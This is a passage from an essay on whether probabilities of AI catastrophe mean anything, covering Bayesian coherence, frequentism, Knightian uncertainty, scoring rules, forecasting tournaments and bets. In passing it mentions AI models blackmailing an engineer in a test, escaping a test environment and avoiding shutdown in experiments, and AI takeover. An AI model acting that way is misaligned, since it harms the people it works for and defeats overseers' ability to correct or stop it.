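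If probabilities are only beliefs, it isn't obvious why they should obey any rules. The usual answer is the Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. It is easiest to see with an event both bettors would survive, such as Congress passing a law next year that requires licences for advanced AI models. Suppose Eva's credence is 10% that the law will pass and 80% that it won't. She treats these as fair prices, so for $10 she will sell a ticket that pays $100 if the law passes, and for $80 a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. An opponent buys both for $90. One of the tickets has to pay out, so he collects $100 and Eva loses $10 whether or not the law passes.

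If her credences added up to 110%, he would sell her both tickets for $110 and she would collect only $100. She avoids a certain loss only if they add up to exactly 100%. Bayesians call credences "coherent" if nobody can build a Dutch book against them. The sceptic's contradictory figures for AI catastrophe and a cyberattack were incoherent in this sense.

Eva could avoid losing money by refusing to bet, and nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if everyone dies. Ramsey soon gave the theory a basis that depends less on what is in people's heads. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats the rules as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that reading, Eva's problem is that she values the same thing in two different ways, and the bets only reveal this. The American statistician Leonard Savage built a full theory along these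 lines in his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*. He listed axioms that he thought a reasonable person's preferences should satisfy, then proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if they assigned a single probability to each event and maximised expected utility.

Coherence is a weak standard, though. Yampolskiy's 99.99% is coherent as long as he gives survival 0.01%, and LeCun can be just as coherent with the figures nearly reversed. According to Dawid, de Finetti also expected people to take full account of what they know and to aim for a good description of the world.

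Bayesians also point out that shared evidence brings coherent people's estimates closer together. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 50%, and they see evidence that both consider 100 times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. Their estimates rise to about 50% and 99%. After a second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength, both are above 99%. But this works only if they agree on how strong the evidence is, and people who argue about AI often don't. If a model tries to blackmail an engineer in a test, one person might see a serious warning and another an artifact of the test. The Bayesian view therefore explains what somebody means by "10%" but gives other people little reason to accept that estimate.

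### Probability as a property of a series

Frequentists think that probabilities belong to things that happen repeatedly. In his 1940 address *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, the mathematician Richard von Mises defines probability using a "kollektiv", an endless sequence of observations, such as throws of a die, in which the share of each result settles towards a limit. That limit is the result's probability. The order must also be so irregular that a gambler couldn't do better by choosing which throws to bet on. No real sequence is endless, but von Mises replies that geometry uses infinite lines even though no real line is infinite.

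He refuses to apply his theory to whether Napoleon was a real person or a solar myth, because that is an isolated fact and not one of a series. He accepts that people call such things "probable" in conversation, much as they talk about having a lot of energy without meaning what a physicist means. His claim is therefore only about the scientific sense of the word. Someone who agrees with him can deny that a 10% chance of extinction is a probability in that sense, but it doesn't follow that 10% is an unreasonable degree of belief.

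Von Mises's view also excludes much more than probabilities of AI catastrophe. The statistician Yap, in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now*, retells von Mises's example of a group of insured 40-year-old men, of whom a fraction of 0.011 died within the year. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that one of these men, Mr X, had a probability of 0.011 of dying, because the figure describes the group. Yap accepts that the same applies in medicine, and thinks students should learn to read "You have a 60% probability of developing diabetes in 5 years" as a statement about a group of people. Anyone who rejects p(doom) because it concerns a single case should, to be consistent, also reject a doctor's estimate of the probability that a particular patient will develop a disease.

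Von Mises supported his point by noting that Mr X belongs to many groups with different death rates. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937) thought this was really an argument for something else. He pointed out that, on von Mises's definition, asking for one man's probability of survival would be meaningless even if the man belonged to only one group.

The lack of an agreed reference class for AI risk is a practical problem that better evidence might reduce, but evidence could not change the rule against assigning probabilities to single cases, because that rule follows from a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor rely only on the practical problem.

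Jerzy Neyman, a Polish statistician who later worked at Berkeley, built the frequentist view into everyday statistics. Suppose a pollster estimates with "95% confidence" that between 40% and 46% of AI researchers support a ban on superintelligence. The 95% describes the pollster's method, which would produce a range containing the true share in about 95 of every 100 polls. It isn't the chance that the true share is in this particular range, because the true share is a fixed number that is either in the range or not. For this reason, according to Utah State University, Neyman avoided the word "probability" and called the range a confidence interval. He gave the full theory in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937).

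Forty years later, Neyman was still answering subjectivists. His *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (1977) quotes their complaint that methods like his are artificial and can't use all the available information. The complaint is strong in the case of AI, because most of what people know about the danger consists of arguments rather than counts of past events.

### Knight and Keynes on what nobody can measure

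People who say that some uncertainty can't be measured usually cite the economist Frank Knight. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, starts with a gambler, who can calculate the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a fire that way, but can estimate it by counting how many buildings have burned. Champagne makers likewise know from experience what share of their bottles will burst, so they treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can't use either method, because the situation is too unlike any other. Knight uses "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

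Building superintelligence looks much more like Knight's example of enlarging a factory than his example of bottling champagne. But Knight gives only limited support to people who decline to state a number. He insists that the manufacturer estimates a probability and also judges how far to trust that estimate. Knight considers it "fatally misleading" to treat the result as an objective probability, but he doesn't tell manufacturers to stop estimating. He also regards uniqueness as a matter of degree, and adds that even when a decision resembles no other, people can look at how often the same person has been right before. Forecasting tournaments do roughly this.

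John Maynard Keynes (1937) drew a similar line in *The General Theory of Employment*. He says that roulette isn't uncertain in his sense and that the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty include the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he writes, but he adds that people have to act anyway, so they behave as if they had multiplied every outcome by its probability.

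Keynes describes how people act when they have no basis for calculating a probability. They assume that the future will be like the present, trust that current prices already reflect the future, and copy the majority because they know their own judgement is worthless. He thought that opinions formed this way could change suddenly and violently. Some estimates of AI risk fit his description uncomfortably well, including the 17.42% estimate, which relied heavily on other people's forecasts.

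The European war began two and a half years after Keynes's article. Britain was already rearming when he wrote it, and ministers evidently considered war likely enough to justify the expense. Keynes may have been right that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of war, but the government still needed some idea of how likely it was.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg devised a set of bets to show that people treat known and unknown chances differently. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball, and the table shows what each bet pays.

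| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0–60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people prefer A to B, and D to C. Both choices seem sensible, because A wins with exactly 30 balls and D with exactly 60, while the number of winning balls for B or C is unknown. But no set of probabilities can explain both choices. Someone who prefers A to B on the basis of probability must think red is more likely than black. C and D pay the same if the ball is yellow, so someone who prefers D to C on the same basis must think black is more likely than red.

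Savage's axioms don't allow this pair of choices. Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, kept to their choices even after reconsidering.

The urn example shows that a person's preferences may not come from any single probability, so their decisions don't always reveal their credence. This weakens the argument that a government which refuses to pay for a precaution must privately consider the risk small. The example doesn't show whether choosing A and D is a mistake.

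Howard Raiffa, a pioneer of decision analysis, argued that they are. Somebody who would rather bet on red than on black would presumably also rather bet on red than on yellow. Now let that person toss a coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. If b of the 60 balls are black, the chance of winning is:

½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3

That is the same as the chance for red, whatever b is. Raiffa concluded that people have no good reason to avoid the unknown colours. Ellsberg's defenders can answer that the coin removes the uncertainty that people dislike, and that bet B doesn't come with a coin. Philosophers and economists still disagree about who is right.

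Even if it is reasonable to avoid gambles with unknown odds, that doesn't settle what to do about AI, because building superintelligence is such a gamble and so is a worldwide ban, which no one has ever tried to enforce.

### Giving a range instead of a number

Some philosophers think a belief based on thin evidence should be described by an imprecise probability, meaning a range or set of probabilities, rather than a single credence. Someone might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% to 30% without favouring any figure in that range. Suppose this person could either face that risk or spin a wheel with a known chance of an equally bad outcome. They would spin if the wheel's chance was below 1%, refuse if it was above 30%, and have no settled preference in between.

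People who hold a range of probabilities also need a rule for making decisions. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would remove the risk completely but bring a certain loss of 5. If the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 30%, the expected loss without the precaution is between 1 and 30. A cautious rule, which economists call maximin expected utility, is to judge each option by its worst expected result within the range. The worst result is a loss of 30 for doing nothing and 5 for the precaution, so someone who follows this rule takes the precaution.

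The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule that leads to the opposite decision. People who follow it keep the existing arrangement unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. At 1%, doing nothing has an expected cost of 1, which is less than the precaution's cost of 5, so they don't take the precaution.

Under Bewley's rule, the decision depends heavily on the existing arrangement. If the precaution were already law, its supporters could defeat a repeal by pointing to the 30% end of the range. Two governments with identical beliefs could therefore keep opposite policies indefinitely. The dispute over whether AI developers or their critics bear the burden of proof is partly about which arrangement to treat as the default.

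Many Bayesians object to probability ranges. They ask how someone who can't choose between 9% and 11% can be sure that the range ends at 30% and not 31%. Defenders reply that the ends can be rough too, and that a rough range still conveys how little the speaker knows.

Adam Elga raised a more technical objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose Eva now gives the licensing law a 1% to 30% chance of passing. Someone offers her a $10 ticket that pays $100 if the law passes, and she turns it down because it might be worth only $1. She then turns down an $85 ticket that pays $100 if the law fails, because it might be worth only $70. Together the tickets would have cost $95 and paid $100 whether or not the law passed, so she has passed up a certain $5 profit. Anyone with a single credence would have bought at least one ticket, the first if their credence was above 10%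 and the second if it was below 15%.

The natural reply is that Eva should treat the two offers as a package if she knows both are coming. Elga disagrees, arguing that once she has turned down the first ticket, that offer is in the past and shouldn't affect whether the second is a good buy. The argument is clever, but people who use ranges seem to risk losing only small sums in unusual circumstances, and some would accept that risk to be honest about what they don't know.

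Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities. Suppose Eva's range for a catastrophe is 1% to 30%, and she sees evidence 11 times as likely in a world headed for that catastrophe as in one that is not. Her range becomes 10% to 82.5%, more than twice as wide as before. If she had started from complete ignorance, with a range of 0 to 100%, no ordinary evidence would have narrowed it. Defenders can answer that hardly anybody is completely ignorant, but "we know nothing" is still a poor starting point for anyone who hopes to learn.

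### How much evidence stands behind a number

A speaker can also give one number and say separately how well supported it is. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser recommend this for intelligence analysts, who often have to advise on one-off events. They call the second judgment analytic confidence, and *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) divides it into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions could differ, and how much new information might change the estimate.

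Knight had argued for a similar separation in 1921. He disagreed with the economist Irving Fisher, who thought there was only one estimate, the feeling of probability. Knight thought that people form an estimate and then judge how reliable it is, and that both affect what they do.

Suppose Fay and Gus both estimate a 10% chance that a company's next AI model will break out of its test environment. Fay has records of 1,000 similar tests, in which 100 models broke out. Gus has records of ten tests, in which one did. The company then runs ten more tests, and five models break out. If each adds the new results to the old ones, Fay's estimate becomes 105 out of 1,010, or 10.4%, and Gus's becomes 6 out of 20, or 30%.

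Before the new tests, anyone who had to make a final decision on the spot could have treated the two estimates alike, unless they shared the common dislike of unknown odds. But Gus had much more reason to pay for further tests, or to put off any step he couldn't reverse. A listener who heard only "10%" from each person would not have known about this difference.

Estimates of extinction are closer to Gus's than to Fay's, and people could easily say so. Someone might say, "10%, but I think reasonable people could say anything from 1% to 50%, and next year's research could move me to 3% or 24%." Listeners can even check part of that statement. A coherent person's credence has to equal the average of what they expect it to become, so 24% must be half as likely as 3%:

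⅓ × 24% + ⅔ × 3% = 10%

Someone who is sure that next year's research will make them more worried should be more worried already.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also ran an experiment with national security professionals and found that each part of analytic confidence had its own effect on how the participants judged high-stakes decisions. So officials can apparently use more information than a percentage alone. Stating analytic confidence separately would also address Goulding's complaint about made-up numbers.

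### Whether training explains the divide

Education probably doesn't explain the whole dispute. Academics may hedge partly because they learned frequentist statistics, and rationalists may give numbers partly because they taught one another Bayes' theorem.

Some evidence supports the part about academics. Spanos (2013), an economist who defends the frequentist approach, writes that it has dominated most applied fields since the 1940s. Lehmann writes in *Jerzy Neyman*, a biographical memoir, that Neyman's approach to theoretical statistics also became dominant in the decades after the 1930s. But students do hear about the subjective view. Yap complains of a habit of teaching it to beginners alongside the other views, and would rather they learned about frequencies first.

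None of this shows what AI researchers learned, and machine learning has its own strong Bayesian school. Judea Pearl won the 2011 Turing Award partly for work on Bayesian networks, which let computers reason with uncertain information. Radford Neal wrote a well-known thesis on Bayesian neural networks in the 1990s under Hinton's supervision. Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006), for years a standard textbook, introduces Bayesian probability in its first chapter with the example of an unrepeatable disaster, the disappearance of the Arctic ice cap by the end of the century.

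The education theory also doesn't fit several individuals. Yudkowsky, a leading populariser of Bayesian reasoning, objects to p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor accept subjective probabilities in principle but reject the ones given for AI catastrophe. The theory will remain a conjecture until someone asks a large number of researchers which courses they took and whether they would state a probability of catastrophe, and then compares people in the same field.

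Whether someone states a probability may depend more on their role at the time than on their education. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey distinguished decisions, which people have to make once and for all, from conclusions, which scientists build up from accumulated evidence. The Mathematical Association of America notes that Bayesian methods are appealing for decisions, but that scientists frown on including a researcher's prior opinions in a conclusion. Bengio fits this distinction well, since he gave a journalist a figure but chaired a report that didn't include one, and his education was the same both times.

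## What scoring can show about a forecaster's catastrophe estimate

Yampolskiy's 99.99% and LeCun's figure of under 0.01% are each coherent, but at least one of them is badly wrong. The standard way to find out whose probabilities to trust is to have forecasters write down a probability for a clearly defined event, wait for the outcome, grade the forecast and publish all the results. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of a few hundred events will be obviously wrong if half of them happen, while one who only ever calls events "plausible" can go a whole career without a clear mistake.

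### Grading one forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The most common is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who says 50% for every event always gets 0.25. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is again better.

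Suppose Hana gives a 20% chance that a particular AI company will publish the weights of its newest model by June.

| | The company publishes | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.61 | 0.22 |

The two rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If Hana had said 0.1% and the company had published, her Brier score would have been 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, while her logarithmic score would have been 6.9. If she had said 0%, her logarithmic score would have been infinite, and her average would have stayed infinite however well she forecast afterward. Huang took that risk when he gave a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030, although nobody could score his forecast if the world did end.

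Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. If Hana's credence is p and she reports f, her expected Brier score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Hana can't change the last term, and the first is smallest when f equals p. With a credence of 20%, she expects a score of 0.16 if she is honest and 0.17 if she says 10% or 30%. Not every formula favors honesty. If a contest graded people on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.32 for an honest 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%, so she would do better by exaggerating.

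Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the logarithmic rule inflates estimates of AI risk anyway. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster with only a rough range in mind will choose the high end, because the penalty for guessing too low is so severe. But suppose Hana finds risks of 0.1% and 9.9% equally believable. Her best report is the average, 5%, and she would expect a worse score if she reported 9.9%. The average is also how likely she thinks the event is, so the rule hasn't distorted her estimate.

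Directly scoring a forecast of extinction is close to useless. If humanity is alive in 2100, someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction by then gets a Brier score of 0.01 and someone who gave 1% gets 0.0001, both of which are excellent. Survival would favour the second forecast by odds of only 1.1 to 1, because the first gave it a 90% chance and the second 99%. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score either forecast. Scoring can therefore help only if a person's scores on other forecasts are evidence about the reliability of this one.

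### Keeping a record

Each Metaculus question has written rules for deciding the answer, and people can revise their probabilities until the question closes. The site then scores these probabilities with a version of the logarithmic rule. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that scores measure skill better as they accumulate over many forecasts, on different topics and over a long time. Some questions are much easier than others, and anyone could get a near-perfect score by predicting that the sun will rise, so Metaculus also has a "Peer score", which compares people with others who forecast the same question.

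Many people keep a private log of their forecasts, which can be as simple as a spreadsheet with a claim, a probability and a date in each row. Later they group the rows by probability and check how often the events happened. If Hana gave 20% to 40 events, about eight should have happened. But even if every one of those probabilities was right, luck could easily have produced any number from three to 13, so she can't tell from this record whether her 20% should have been 15% or 25%. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

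The bigger problem is that many public predictions can't be graded. Open Philanthropy found that historical long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess, and that even for precise ones, the information needed to check them may be secret, unreliable or lost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a recent case. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes an annual *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next 12 months, and grades the previous year's. Of last year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, under the strict rule that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. The final prediction in the 2026 edition is "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will grade it.

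### What Tetlock's tournaments established

Most of the evidence that some people really are better forecasters comes from Philip Tetlock and his collaborators. His first large project, *Expert Political Judgment*, collected political experts' forecasts, mostly for one, three or five years ahead. The experts did better than chance, according to Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, although people often cite the project as proof that experts do no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. The experts struggled to beat people from other fields and, on matters such as changes of leader, simple extrapolation. Their accuracy fell as they forecast further ahead.

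The Good Judgment Project, which began in 2011 as part of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, produced more encouraging results. Every year it labelled its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and they generally stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. An hour of training in probability also made volunteers more accurate. However, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reports that participants made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. The tournament is therefore strong evidence about forecasts of the next few months, but Hinton and Bengio's estimates cover decades.

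There is a little evidence on forecasts over longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and other forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 his team could grade all the answers. Tetlock and colleagues report that specialists in nuclear proliferation had a better average Brier score than everyone else (0.034 against 0.057), and that they beat a formula that was given the actual rate at which countries went nuclear. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for the others.

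So expertise can improve forecasts as far as 25 years ahead, at least on some subjects. Nobody knows whether AI safety is one of them. The study was also small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and the researchers chose events that were neither very common nor very rare. The events in about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions happened within 25 years. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Their scores therefore can't show whether any of them could tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, the sort of distinction that matters for AI catastrophe.

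The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 100 years, so Tetlock's team can't finish scoring that estimate until 2097.

### Whether the extra digits carry information

Researchers can test critics' claim that forecasters are falsely precise. If the difference between 60% and 70% is just noise, rounding forecasts should not make them less accurate.

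Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions in the Good Judgment Project. They divided the probability scale into categories like those analysts express in words, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category. With three categories, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores before and after. The table shows how much worse the average score became.

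| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, as in "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31% | 562% |
| Three, as in low, medium or high confidence | 12% | 236% |
| Seven of equal width | 2% | 40% |
| The seven that US intelligence recommended in 2015 | 0.7% | 6% |

The percentage losses for superforecasters look so large partly because their original scores were close to zero, so even a small increase is a large proportion. Their median losses were smaller, at 142% for two categories and 10% for seven equal ones. Even so, coarse categories lost the most information from the best forecasters. The forecasters gave numbers rather than words, so the study measures the accuracy lost to rounding and leaves out any further confusion over what the words mean.

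The results for low probabilities are more mixed. When the researchers rounded everything between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, the superforecasters' median score got 32% worse. The median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the logarithmic rule, apparently because many ordinary forecasters had been too sure that unlikely events wouldn't happen. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but that describes the superforecasters much better than everyone else.

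This matters because most disagreement about AI catastrophe is over low probabilities. LeCun's 0.01%, Carlsmith's original 5% and Ord's 10% would all fall into the bottom category and be rounded to 7%, though the people who give these figures mean different things and a government might act differently on each. The study shows that skilled forecasters can make meaningful distinctions in that range for elections and wars a few months ahead, but it gives no evidence that anyone can do so for AI over a century.

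### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an enormous record wouldn't be enough to identify a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that, even if it is one in a million. Each would have to make about a hundred million (10⁸) forecasts before the accurate forecaster had a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion (10¹²) under the Brier score.

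The calculation assumes that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so only 1% of the questions fall below Greg's floor. On those questions, his expected logarithmic score is worse than Fran's by about 0.01. Averaged over all the questions, the gap is about 0.01², or 0.0001. With the Brier score, the gap is about 0.01² on those questions and 0.01³ overall.

Luck also affects both scores. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so luck moves an average over N questions by roughly √(0.1/N). For Fran's advantage to show, that has to be much smaller than the gap between them, which gives:

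- logarithmic rule: N ≈ 1/0.01⁴ = 10⁸
- Brier score: N ≈ 1/0.01⁶ = 10¹²

The algebra is correct, but this is a very inefficient way to detect Greg's errors. He and Fran both answer 99% of the questions correctly, so nearly all of the grading is wasted. They also answer different questions, so one of them may get luckier events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those questions would be about rare events.

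It is much quicker to look at the rare events alone. Suppose Greg gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% had been right for all of them, about three should have happened, and the chance of none would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

That already counts against him, and a busy forecasting site could collect 300 such questions fairly quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong. But the test is fair only if the judges pick the questions before they know the answers and the events are reasonably independent, which rules out 300 questions about the same company in the same year.

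The test also can't identify the correct probability. If the true chance of each event was 0.5%, there would still be a 22% chance that none happened. Lower forecasts also take far more questions to test. To cast the same doubt on a forecast of 0.1%, about 3,000 events would have to fail to happen, and for LeCun's 0.01%, about 30,000.

Underestimates can be detected much sooner than overestimates, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out. If Greg had given each of the 300 events a chance of one in a million and just one had happened, the probability of that result under his estimates would have been about 0.03%.

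### Why a good record doesn't reach extinction

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 events a 1% chance, and three of them happen. The record looks perfect, but half of the events might have had a 2% chance and the other half almost none. Good calibration shows that the forecasts were right on average. An estimate of AI extinction is a single forecast, and it could be far off without noticeably changing that average.

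Greg may also have got the others right by looking up similar cases, such as past coups in comparable countries. Someone could be very good at that and have no special insight into superintelligence, for which there is no agreed set of similar cases.

Recent experience with AI suggests that forecasting skill doesn't automatically transfer from one subject to another. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd graded his own and other people's predictions against what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. These results cover a single period of unusually fast progress,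 which favours anyone who always predicts fast progress. Still, they are a reason not to treat a good record on elections as a qualification for forecasting AI.

It is better to score forecasters on their predictions about AI. Some defenders of forecasting suggest trusting sceptics less if AI keeps surprising them. This is reasonable for the part of the question about whether anyone will build superintelligence, because people who have predicted AI milestones accurately have earned some trust on that.

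The chance of catastrophe if somebody does build AI far more intelligent than people is much harder to test. Researchers could ask forecasters how often next year's models will try to avoid shutdown in experiments, or whether a new training method will prevent this, and grade the answers. Forecasters who scored well would probably understand AI behaviour better than those who scored badly. But nobody has a record of predicting whether people can control machines far more intelligent than themselves, because no such machines have existed. A pessimist and an optimist could also predict the same result for every experiment over the next five years and still disagree about what happens afterwards.

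### Grading forecasters against one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful thinking about questions that nobody can resolve. Good forecasters are split into separate groups, and each person is paid according to how closely they predict the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to try to forecast accurately, each person's best strategy is to do the same. The Forecasting Research Institute used this method for the long-range questions in the XPT.

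To test reciprocal scoring, the researchers asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including oil prices, the weather and Covid cases. They randomly told some that the Brier score would determine their prizes, some that reciprocal scoring would, and the rest that nobody would grade them. On the main measure of accuracy, the first two groups did equally well and beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than the Brier score group but better than the ungraded group.

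The experiment is good evidence that the method can motivate people, but the reciprocal group was trying to match a panel of 17 superforecasters who were competing for prizes based on what actually happened. In a tournament about extinction, by contrast, each group tries to match another group whose forecasts will never be scored against the outcome.

In a second study from the same paper, two teams that had no contact estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid. They ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research by others supported some of the rankings, such as the low ranking of a ban on only large gatherings, but gave less support to the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

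Although the forecasters agreed with each other, their forecasts were too low. In August 2020 their median forecast for that year was 280,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Seven of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards said their forecasts had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

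Karger and colleagues illustrate the main theoretical weakness with three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, do a quick search and say 100 million, or do no research and say zero. Once they expect one another to say zero, nobody gains by doing the work. Karger and colleagues solve this by assuming that at least one person always works hard, that the others know this, and that everyone who works hard expects to arrive at the same answer.

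The last assumption is doubtful for AI extinction, because people who have studied the question for years disagree by factors of a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters can now skip the research and slightly adjust the median from the previous tournament. Estimates might then converge from one tournament to the next even if nobody had learned anything. A forecaster with private information, such as the result of an unpublished safety test, would also have a reason to ignore it if the other group couldn't know about it.

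Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because accuracy feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. They don't claim that reciprocal scoring solves this problem, but they think it would help and would be worth having even if it improved only forecasts that look one to five years ahead.

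### A forecast that will soon come due

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has one of the oldest recorded forecasts in the field. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He left his forecast unchanged at the end of 2011, but has since made it easier to grade by defining what would count. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gave a 50% chance by that year to "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do.

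A forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens, so Legg's score alone won't show whether he was right. Comparing it with other people's scores will be more informative. A sceptic who says 10% will get 0.81 if minimal AGI arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't. Legg's probability that it arrives is five times the sceptic's, and the sceptic's probability that it doesn't is 1.8 times Legg's. Either result would be a reason to trust whoever scores better somewhat more about the timing of AI, but a single result could easily be luck.

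Even this forecast may be hard to resolve. Under Legg's proposed test, a system must pass a broad set of ordinary human tasks, and teams with full access to it must then spend months looking for weaknesses without finding any. A system released a month before the deadline could meet his definition, but the teams would still be testing it when the deadline passed. Another of his forecasts was also hard to resolve. In 2011 he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, able to see, hear, move, use language and solve simple new problems, having learned nearly all of these abilities. Nobody had built a single system like that by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, arguably qualified, so the prediction either came true about three years late or was wrong, depending on how strictly one reads it.

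Legg has been much less definite about catastrophe. In 2011 an interviewer asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

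## Whether bets can test a belief in catastrophe

Legg risked nothing by answering "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Many rationalists and some economists think people who make public predictions should have something to lose if they are wrong, so they challenge one another to bet.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2012), in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, argues that betting costs a bullshitter more than it costs someone who knows the subject, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He was defending Nate Silver's offer of a bet to a critic. Silver's election model favoured Barack Obama, and the public editor of *The New York Times*, which hosted Silver's blog, thought the offer made him look partisan. Tabarrok answered that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied, and could toss a coin to choose. Silver would then have no reason to care who won, only whether his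 odds were right.

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, wanted scientists in general to bet on their claims, because he thought universities reward a good story more than a correct one. Alfred Wegener published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, thereby claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave his 20% estimate unchallenged.

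Wegener or his heirs could have spent the winnings. Someone who bets on human extinction and wins can't collect.

### A loan that doom cancels

The economist Bryan Caplan avoids this problem by having the optimist pay first. In January 2017 he gave Yudkowsky $100. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while any biological humans are "running around" on the Earth's surface, so Caplan would win even if AI had taken over and killed nearly everyone.

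Let p be the probability that AI ends the world in time, and r the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. Yudkowsky gets $100 now and pays $200 about 13 years later with probability 1 − p. He breaks even if:

100 = 200(1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

The bet favours Yudkowsky if the probability of doom is above the break-even level, and Caplan if it is below. The break-even probability is 50% at a real interest rate of zero and about 35% at 2%. At 5.5% it falls to about zero, because Caplan could double his money without betting. He describes the wager as mainly a bet that real rates will stay below 5.5%.

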